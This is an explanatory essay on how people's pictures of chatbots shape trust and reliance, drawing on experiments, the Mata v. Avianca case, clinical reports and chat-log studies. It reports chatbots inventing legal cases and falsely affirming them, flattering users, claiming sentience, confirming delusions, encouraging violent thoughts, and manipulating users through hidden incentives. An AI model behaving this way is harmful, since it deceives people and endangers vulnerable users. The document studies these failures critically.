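People can also do worse by rejecting a chatbot's correct answers. Researchers call a general reluctance to use a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". Ibrahim and colleagues list earlier errors, unease about automation and overconfidence in one's own ability among its causes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites research in which people who avoided a language model's advice missed out on better results. In the six-question experiment, some participants distrusted the chatbot by default and put web search first on every question. One said that chatbots "were mostly wrong", though half of the answers were right.

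Whether skepticism pays depends on how often the chatbot is right. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, a the share of right answers that a user accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that the user manages to correct. If a user who rejects a right answer always ends up with a wrong one, the user's accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

One hypothetical user accepts every answer (a = 1, c = 0). Another is skeptical, accepting 80% of the right answers and correcting 60% of the wrong ones (a = 0.8, c = 0.6).

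| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Accepts everything | Skeptical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 95% | 79% |

Skeptical users do much better in an experiment where the chatbot is wrong half the time than with a chatbot that rarely errs. Researchers who study overreliance have to include plenty of errors to have enough to observe, which makes trust look more harmful in their experiments than it is with a more accurate chatbot. Errors have also become harder to find. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all their questions from a collection on which chatbots had done badly, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

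The formula counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes affect people more than others. Someone who ignores a chatbot's correct advice about a delivery van may end up with slightly less cargo space. For the woman taking warfarin, one false reassurance could outweigh hundreds of answers she was right to accept.

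## Experiments that change how people picture a chatbot

The country experiment measured people's existing opinions of ChatGPT. To find out whether such opinions affect behavior, researchers have to randomly give people different descriptions of the same chatbot and compare how they use it. They also have to check that the descriptions changed how people picture the chatbot, because people don't always believe what a researcher tells them.

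### One chatbot, three motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues asked 310 people to try a mental-health companion chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They randomly assigned each participant to be told that the chatbot cared about its users, that it had no motives, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half the participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that replies by following simple rules.

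| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: effective at mental-health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

One sentence about the chatbot's motives changed users' trust in GPT-3 by 1.3 points. It made no difference with ELIZA, probably because ELIZA's replies were so bad. Users mostly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense, and describing it as caring didn't make up for that. A description seems to matter most when the chatbot's behavior can be interpreted in more than one way.

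People were also more likely to believe a positive description of the chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was malicious.

The evidence on behavior is weaker. The three groups had conversations of about the same length. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more warmly and got warmer replies, while the opposite happened to people who thought it was manipulative, but the trends in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' data are slight. Among GPT-3 users who thought it was manipulative, later messages tended to be less positive, with a correlation of −0.16 or −0.18 depending on the software that scored them. Users who thought it was caring did not become more positive over time. For this analysis the researchers grouped people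 by what they believed afterward rather than by what they had been told, so some people may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation had gone badly.

The experiment therefore shows that a description can cause trust, but not that it can cause reliance, because nobody had to act on the chatbot's advice.

### Machines, tools and companions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain what a complicated thing such as a chess computer does. From the physical stance, a person predicts the computer's next move from the currents in its circuits. From the design stance, the person ignores the circuits and assumes that the computer does what its makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, the person treats the computer as an agent that wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, and so expects it to move the queen. People can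 take the intentional stance toward a chess computer without supposing that it feels anything.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, turned the three stances into three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos had the same narrator, a similar introduction and a similar passage on how models learn from data. They differed in the rest:

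- The machine video, for the physical stance, explained next-word prediction. It used the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the…", which a model might continue with "beach" or "mountains".
- The tool video, for the design stance, listed uses and gave tips, such as asking for the top tourist attractions in Paris and not just about Paris.
- The companion video, for the intentional stance, compared using a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". It drew the model as a robot, where the other two drew a labeled box.

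The machine video fits Dennett's scheme loosely, since next-word prediction is a procedure rather than physics. But the video is close to the autocomplete view, because its narrator said that models "simply predict what word comes next".

In November 2024, 470 Americans who knew little about AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating for capacities such as reasoning and remembering to 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups, and raised the average for emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. Hardly anyone in any group thought a model could get tired or have other bodily experiences. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard.

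People who watched the machine or tool video gave about the same ratings as people who watched no video when asked how much language models think and feel. Those who watched the machine video, a plain explanation of next-word prediction, felt more positive about language models than those who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48).

The companion video made language models seem more intelligent and more emotional, but people who watched it trusted the models' output least (4.31). Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77), with the other two groups in between. Both the tool and machine videos made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

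### What the videos did to reliance

Chen and colleagues ran a second study in August 2025 with 604 new participants and the same videos. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question appeared beside a reply from a made-up system called Theta. The replies were either right or wrong and either consistent or self-contradictory, with two replies for each combination. One contradictory reply stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there.

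The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but none of the videos changed how much people relied on Theta overall. In all four groups, participants gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time.

The videos did affect how people treated contradictions. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones. After the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. A contradiction cut the odds of agreement to about a third of their usual level among people who had seen no video, and to about a fifth among those who had seen the machine video. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004).

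However, the extra caution could not have made anyone more accurate, because half of the contradictory replies and half of the consistent ones were right. Participants were right about 45% of the time in both cases. They agreed with wrong replies more often than with right ones (80% against 71%), perhaps because the true answers to these questions are surprising. Outside the laboratory, contradictory replies are probably wrong more often than consistent ones, so the same caution would be more useful there.

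People's pictures of a chatbot may still affect reliance despite the overall figures, because the videos were too weak to test the idea properly. As in the country experiment, participants in the second study who credited language models with more cognitive ability agreed with Theta more often, while emotional ability made no detectable difference. Each extra point of cognitive ability went with about 1.18 times the odds of agreement. The companion video had raised these ratings by only half a point in the first study. Even if the whole link is causal, half a point would raise agreement from 75% to about 76.5%, too small a change for a study of this size to detect.

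Using the chatbot also undid some of the videos' effect. Among people who saw the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive ability after working with Theta gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 from those who rated them first. The corresponding ratings in the tool group were 4.79 and 5.33. Working through eight questions with an unreliable assistant lowered perceived ability by about as much as the companion video had raised it.

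### Cover letters with planted errors

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the machine video's. The researchers had 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools each spend up to 20 minutes in a laboratory writing a cover letter for a customer-service job. When a participant pressed Tab, a writing assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the letter. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

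Beforehand, half of the participants watched a four-minute video that gave them a functional understanding of the assistant, meaning how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also gave them a structural understanding, meaning how it worked. They were told that a language model writes a list of likely continuations, that software filters the list, and that the text already in the letter affects what comes next. People did learn from the longer video. For example, 79% of its viewers knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the others.

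Rismani and colleagues found that the finished letters of people who understood the assistant contained more errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation for their length, as counted by Grammarly. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which researchers usually call moderate. The team had expected these people to catch more of the assistant's mistakes.

| Measure | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works | Effect size |
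| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | r = 0.35 (p = 0.015) |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 14.6% | 22.6% | r = 0.25 (p = 0.084) |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 | d = 0.60 (p = 0.022) |

Here r is an effect size based on ranking the participants, and 0.3 counts as medium. In a 300-word letter, the first row amounts to about two flawed suggestions in one group and three in the other. Both groups were avoiding mistakes, since picking suggestions at random would have produced 40% flawed ones. The result in the second row could easily be due to chance. The third does not meet the stricter standard the researchers set because they were testing five opinions at once.

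The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no real difference between the groups. The longer video seems to have affected only which suggestions people took and how many mistakes they left in.

There are several reasons to doubt even that. Rismani and colleagues first ran a pilot with eight people and found the opposite result. Among people who had learned only how to use the assistant, 22% of the suggestions they accepted were flawed, compared with 11% among people who had also learned how it worked. Eight people are far too few to settle anything, but the main study had only 24 in each group, and the reversal shows how much these percentages can vary.

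Native English speakers, who may spot grammatical slips more easily, were also unevenly divided, making up 67% of the group with the short video and 42% of the group with the long one. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in flawed suggestions per 100 words was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). They did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters.

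The longer video may simply have tired people. Everyone who saw the short video correctly rejected the statement that the assistant "does not rely on AI", but about a fifth of those who saw the long one did not. Rismani and colleagues think these participants misread the question, since all of them talked about the assistant as an AI system in interviews. People who misread a short sentence after nine minutes of instruction might also miss a misspelled word.

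### Vigilance or confidence

If both results are real, learning how a language model works made people more careful in one experiment and less careful in the other. Vigilance may explain the first result. Someone who knows that a model builds its answer word by word has a reason to expect that the end may not agree with the beginning. Rismani and colleagues suggest that overtrust explains the second. Being told how the system works may make it seem competent, or make people feel in control of it, so they check it less.

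Some of what Rismani's participants reported fits the confidence explanation. The better-informed group found the assistant easier to use and was slightly more inclined to call its suggestions error-free, though the second difference could be due to chance. One participant in that group reported being able to use the suggestions effectively "or dismiss them if they are bad". But the questionnaire had no question about how much people trusted the assistant, and Rismani and colleagues offer overtrust only as an interpretation of the results.

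Chen's results fit poorly with the idea that confidence is enough to make people careless. All the videos made people surer of their ratings of language models, and the machine video also made them more confident in using one. Yet the machine video reduced reliance on contradictory replies, and the tool video raised confidence and trust without raising reliance. These comparisons are indirect, because Chen and colleagues measured confidence in the first study and reliance in the second, with different people.

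The kind of mistake may matter more than either explanation suggests. People who learn that a model predicts likely continuations of well-written text have reason to expect contradictions, but if anything they should expect good grammar. In Rismani's experiment that reasonable expectation was wrong, because the mistakes came from a separate instruction that the researchers had added. Learning that software filters the suggestions could have strengthened the expectation. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but viewers might have supposed that it removed mistakes too.

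According to this explanation, a lesson makes people watch for the errors it leads them to expect and relax about other errors. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The tasks also differed. Theta's users only had to choose between two answers, while the letter writers were composing under a time limit and could tell themselves they would fix a mistake later.

The finding on contradictions deserves more weight than the one on cover letters. It is based on 604 people, and the researchers predicted that kind of effect. The finding on cover letters is based on 48 people and went against both the prediction and the pilot. It is still a useful warning against assuming that people who understand a chatbot better will supervise it better.

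### Lessons that go beyond the mechanism

Neither the machine video nor the longer assistant video covered false answers. Trials of AI literacy, usually defined as the ability to understand AI and use it critically, have tested fuller lessons.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants predicted the next token, imitated model answers to questions, and chose between two replies as human raters do in reinforcement learning. A wrong choice raised their "loss", as it would for a model. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to give to a children's charity, to hand over money for no stated reason, or, less directly, to choose a hotel marked "Featured".

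Among the 274 participants, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, which would lower a 50% chance of being persuaded to about 37%. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66% and participants knew that the payments were pretend.

The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups and did not predict resistance either. The tutorial seems to have changed behavior through something other than these two attitudes, which are the ones a survey would normally measure.

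The tutorial may have reduced persuasion for reasons other than its explanation of next-word prediction. Fan and colleagues also put manipulative messages among the training examples, asked participants to write persuasive text as the model, and showed how a chatbot uses emotional appeals and personal details. People who have just practiced these techniques may recognize them a few minutes later. The tutorial reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the appeal for the charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may make people resist good advice too. However, participants who had taken it rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did, so they had not become hostile to chatbots in general.

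In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they can be wrong, then practiced judging replies and improving their questions. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

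| Behavior | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a suggested question that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a question that lacked information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest result is that pupils who had been to the workshop were twice as likely to ask the chatbot follow-up questions after a poor first exchange. The most accurate users in the experiment on delivery vehicles did the same. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether a reply was correct. As in Fan's trial, questionnaires were little help, since neither the pupils' opinions of AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits predicted what they did.

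Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. In addition, 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker than average, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. Because the workshop combined an explanation with practice, it is also unclear which of the two helped. The title of a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, on a trial that Clerc and colleagues cite, reports that a short AI-literacy lesson "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations".

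A third approach skips the general lesson and points out problems as they occur. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposes the manipulative tactics of a chatbot with a hidden incentive. People who saw these disclosures changed their beliefs less in response to the chatbot. They also doubted its good faith much more, but did not necessarily think it less competent. That picture is more accurate, since a manipulative chatbot can still be very capable.

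The disclosures changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than how much they intended to rely on its advice. But the effect on their opinion of the advice lasted even after the researchers told everyone, including the control group, the chatbot's goal. Learning the goal at the end did not have the same effect as seeing the tactics. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so a bad experience with one chatbot affected people's opinion of others.

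Approaches that named specific failures or had people practice checking have had better results so far. The tutorial, the workshop and the disclosures all changed behavior or beliefs in the intended direction. The machine video did not change overall reliance, and the explanation of the writing assistant may have been harmful. However, this comparison is across studies with different tasks and participants. A proper test would randomly assign people to learn about the mechanism, the failures, both or neither, and then count how many right and wrong answers they accept.

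It is also unclear how long these lessons last. Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session as the tutorial, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. Kempton's informant Bill forgot his better theory of how the furnace worked within seven months.

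## Court cases, clinical reports and chat logs

People in the experiments lost little by following a bad answer, but court records, medical case reports and saved conversations cover people who lost money, jobs or their health. Some of these people said what they thought the chatbot was. Some misused it by giving it a task it did badly, others by letting it make decisions they should have made themselves, and a few told it they wanted to hurt someone. A belief that helps explain one kind of misuse, such as a lawyer's bad research, may have nothing to do with another, such as violence.

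### A "super search engine"

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience but practiced in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), federal judge P. Kevin Castel described what Schwartz did next, quoting his prompts and sworn testimony.

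Schwartz had never used ChatGPT. He had heard about it from his family and the press, and "falsely assumed" that it was "like a super search engine". According to a news report on the Washington Courts website, he also believed it had greater reach than standard databases.

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. It replied that bankruptcy did so, but cited no cases. He asked for case law, then for "specific holdings", then for more cases, and the model described cases that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He had only excerpts, and he quoted from them in the brief.

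| Date in 2023 | What happened | What Schwartz later said he had thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | His colleague Peter LoDuca files the brief | ChatGPT could not be inventing cases |
| March 15 | Avianca's lawyers write that they cannot find most of the cases | ChatGPT was finding them somewhere, and perhaps they were unpublished or hard to get |
| April 11–12 | Castel orders copies of the cases | The judge could not find them either |
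| April 25 | The lawyers file excerpts that ChatGPT had written | He "still could not fathom" that it had made up several cases |
| May 4 | Castel orders LoDuca to justify the filings | ChatGPT's search must have a "major flaw" |
| May 25 | Schwartz admits that the cases are fake | |

The search-engine view explains why a failed search did not alarm Schwartz. A search engine can return an outdated or irrelevant page, but not one that nobody wrote. When he looked for *Varghese* and found nothing, he could therefore conclude that ChatGPT had better access than he did. According to Inner City Press's live notes from the hearing, he said he thought Google could not find every case. On May 4, he still blamed faulty searching.

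His behavior does not perfectly fit the view of ChatGPT as a search engine, though. He told it to argue a point, as people might tell a junior lawyer to do. He also asked it whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". Few people would ask Google whether one of its results was real. Like many people in the interview studies, he seems to have had more than one picture of the chatbot.

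Judge Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz had no idea before May 4 that ChatGPT could make up cases. By then, Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, realized that the judge could not find the cases and failed to find two of them himself. He also changed his account of ChatGPT's assurances about *Varghese*. In May, he presented them as having misled him, but in June he said they had confirmed his suspicions. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance" (deliberately not confirming what one suspects).

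Schwartz had a reason to stress an honest misunderstanding, since it is a better excuse than conscious avoidance. It is still fairly easy to believe that he first took ChatGPT for a search engine, because he was new to it and a lawyer who knowingly cites fake cases can expect the other side to look them up. That mistake probably helps to explain the brief of March 1, but it doesn't explain the ten weeks between Avianca's reply and his admission very well.

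LoDuca checked the brief's style and signed it without reading any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. His part is therefore not explained by any picture of ChatGPT.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

Lawyers and other people kept filing invented cases after *Mata* became famous. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed. The database contained about 712 cases in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

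The problem may have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The other 944 cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held in December 2025. Charlotin evidently keeps finding older decisions, so the recent figures will probably rise too. Late additions could erase much of the fall between the first and third quarters, but it would take far more of them to raise the fourth quarter's rate from about two cases a day to the first quarter's five.

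Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), however, cites a study that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. In that study, GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models, or software that checks citations, could still explain the drop. Lawyers are not using AI less. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

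People still submit AI-invented cases to courts despite so much publicity, and a law librarian told Michigan Public for *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that this surprised her. Many of these people aren't lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a breakdown, updated to April 2026, of 1,345 incidents involving 803 people representing themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that courts have observed that people without lawyers often don't know AI can invent cases and can't use commercial legal databases to check. Punishing one of them does little to warn others, who may never have heard of *Mata*.

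404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects lawyers' explanations from court records. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Others mentioned a three-day deadline, vertigo, malware or a lost internet connection. Some described a mistaken picture of AI. A California lawyer who was fined $10,000 said he had not known that AI often makes up sources.

Lawyers have also applied the search-engine view to newer AI tools from legal database companies. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used an AI product from Lexis "as a natural language search engine". He had never had a problem with it and ignored its warning to check citations. A lawyer in Louisiana said she had mistakenly used an AI tool from Westlaw, Lexis's main competitor, to verify her citations. The view is more reasonable for these tools than it was for ChatGPT in early 2023, because both companies run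 databases of real cases. Publicity about ChatGPT may not have made lawyers suspicious of a brand they had trusted for years.

These court records are strong evidence that people failed to check citations, but weak evidence of what they thought AI was. All these people were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them, and a lawyer who knew the risk but skipped the check to save time would have good reason to plead ignorance. In most of the recent cases in Charlotin's database, the court did not even name the AI tool.

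### Delusions about conscious chatbots

Clinicians face a different difficulty because a patient's picture of a chatbot may be a symptom of illness. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. News reports often use "AI psychosis" to describe cases where someone develops delusions while using a chatbot heavily, though psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganized thinking.

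The largest set of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. The most common theme, present in 47 of these, was a belief that the AI was conscious. Religious themes appeared in 18 and mystical or "technospiritual" ones in 17. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs.

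These delusion cases are weaker evidence that the person view is dangerous than they first appear. In the Ipsos survey, 17% of Americans believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 46% of the people in these cases. Taken literally, those figures would make believers about four times as likely as other people to be among the cases. But the support group's form asked relatives whether the person had said that the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person" and had no such question about religion or mysticism, so the group probably received more reports of that belief than it otherwise would have. The reports also came only from people who wanted to report harm, and nobody verified them. Morrin and colleagues treat them as an early warning and do not claim that chatbots caused the illness.

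*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and gave him medication, but after six weeks he had improved little. By then, he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. He had delusions before his chatbot use escalated, so a belief about the chatbot can't have started them, although the conversations may have slowed his recovery.

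Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s whose mania was due to substance use. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Agreement from a source that seems well informed might be enough to cause harm, whether or not he thought the chatbot was conscious.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that the condition comes from a vulnerable person's heavy use combined with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to state falsehoods. This explanation does not depend on any one picture of language models either. People with psychosis have built new technology into their delusions for over a century, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes, but a chatbot, unlike a radio or a satellite, replies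 to them.

### When the chatbot says it is conscious

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied those replies in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. A language model labeled the messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, close to their agreement with each other (0.61).

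The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 80% contained flattery or other signs of telling users what they wanted to hear. In these conversations, the chatbots kept supplying the view of themselves as persons, which surveys treat as something people bring to a conversation. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into new conversations. The chatbot told the user that this had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

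Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues cannot tell whether these messages kept people talking or whether people who talked for longer prompted more of them. They also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported such spirals, and found that the chatbots still behave in similar ways.

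Some religious delusions don't involve the oracle view. One user in Moore's study cast themselves as the spiritual authority, trying to found a church and writing at length as a prophet who would unite the figures of several religions. People who treat the chatbot as the authority are easier to find in a much larger study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

### Treating Claude as an authority

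In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to measure how often a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, then summarized groups of similar conversations.

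Anthropic gives these rates for the severe level:

| What the conversation contained | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Claude confirmed delusions or gave fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user systematically handed over moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user handed over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| The user treated Claude as a supreme or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |
| The user's sense of identity depended on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |

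Severe submission to Claude's authority appeared in roughly 385 of the 1.5 million conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the example Sharma and colleagues use, would have about 26,000 such conversations daily. Milder deference, such as calling Claude the expert on something, appeared in about 1 in 175 conversations.

People who gave Claude moderate or severe authority over them most often treated it as an expert or mentor. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions, and fewer addressed it as a god, a parent or a husband. But the ratings wrongly included the second most common group, people who made Claude call *them* master, which was the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Some of the conversations were also roleplay, so a person who typed "I submit" may not have meant it.

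Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" passes unless the human chose "severe".

Conversations in which people gave Claude more authority were also more likely to carry a risk that Claude would mislead them or make their decisions for them. This fits the oracle view, but the same model rated both authority and risk from the same text, and the definitions overlap. For example, telling Claude "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severely surrendering moral judgment, and almost any reader would also count it as treating Claude as an authority. Some of the link therefore comes from the way the scales work.

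A few conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some later wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell Claude.

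Claude rarely had to push users, who asked what to do, accepted the answer and came back for the next step. Some were in no state to decide for themselves. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe distress or another serious vulnerability, and one user who depended on Claude wrote that "my brain cannot hold structure alone". Like Angela, who called her chatbot a big sister, they may have turned to Claude out of need and later come to see it as an authority.

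### Deliberate harm to others

None of these studies shows that picturing a chatbot in a particular way leads people to harm others on purpose. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so their results do not cover fraudsters or hackers. Such people may not need any particular picture, since a chatbot can write a convincing fraudulent email whether the user thinks of it as a program or a friend.

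Morrin and colleagues found harm to others in five of their 185 reports, but even that number is shaky. Before a third person settled disagreements, the two raters agreed on 93.5% of reports, mostly because both saw no such harm. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, takes this into account:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

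The kappa was only 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 91% of the reports.

One of Moore's 19 logs shows the clearest connection between a belief and a wish to do harm. The user believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and concluded that they had to kill the company's employees. The person view was thus part of the user's reasoning for violence, along with the belief about genocide. The user was also in love with the chatbot, felt watched, and died by suicide while messaging it. Across the 19 logs, the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

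A single case of a person with several severe delusions cannot show that believing in conscious AI makes people violent. If the Ipsos figure is roughly right, tens of millions of American adults believe that sentient AI exists, and a study would have to compare their rate of violence with that of people who don't.

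## Why some people dismiss risks from AI

The user in Moore's logs feared AI because of delusions, but milder fear is common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Most people who worry about human survival reached that opinion without an accurate picture of how a chatbot works. In Searchlight's survey a year earlier, 28% of Americans picked the right explanation of how a chatbot answers. Even if all of them were worried about human survival, about 45% of the public would be worried without having picked that explanation.

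People who hold the program view and regard AI as a mere tool can still be afraid of it. Although they have no reason to fear that an AI will turn against its makers, they have good reason to worry about makers with bad intentions. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

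### How many people dismiss the danger

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys, leaving out polls of volunteers who sign up online. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

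Roser also takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if even a small risk counts, but the figure is weak evidence of how likely people think the danger is. Far fewer say that extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

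A quarter of the voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it as one of their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did name AI, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. About 5% of the other voters named AI as a top issue. The percentages are rounded, so the small gap between these groups is unreliable, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity didn't lead many voters to treat it as a leading political issue.

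*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people don't engage with warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate compounding growth, and see no connection to their own lives. None of these psychological reasons involves a belief about how a language model works.

People who aren't worried about extinction may still want AI companies to be careful. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 25% were unconcerned about human survival. These two groups must overlap by at least 11% of the public, so at least two in five of the unconcerned supported the standards.

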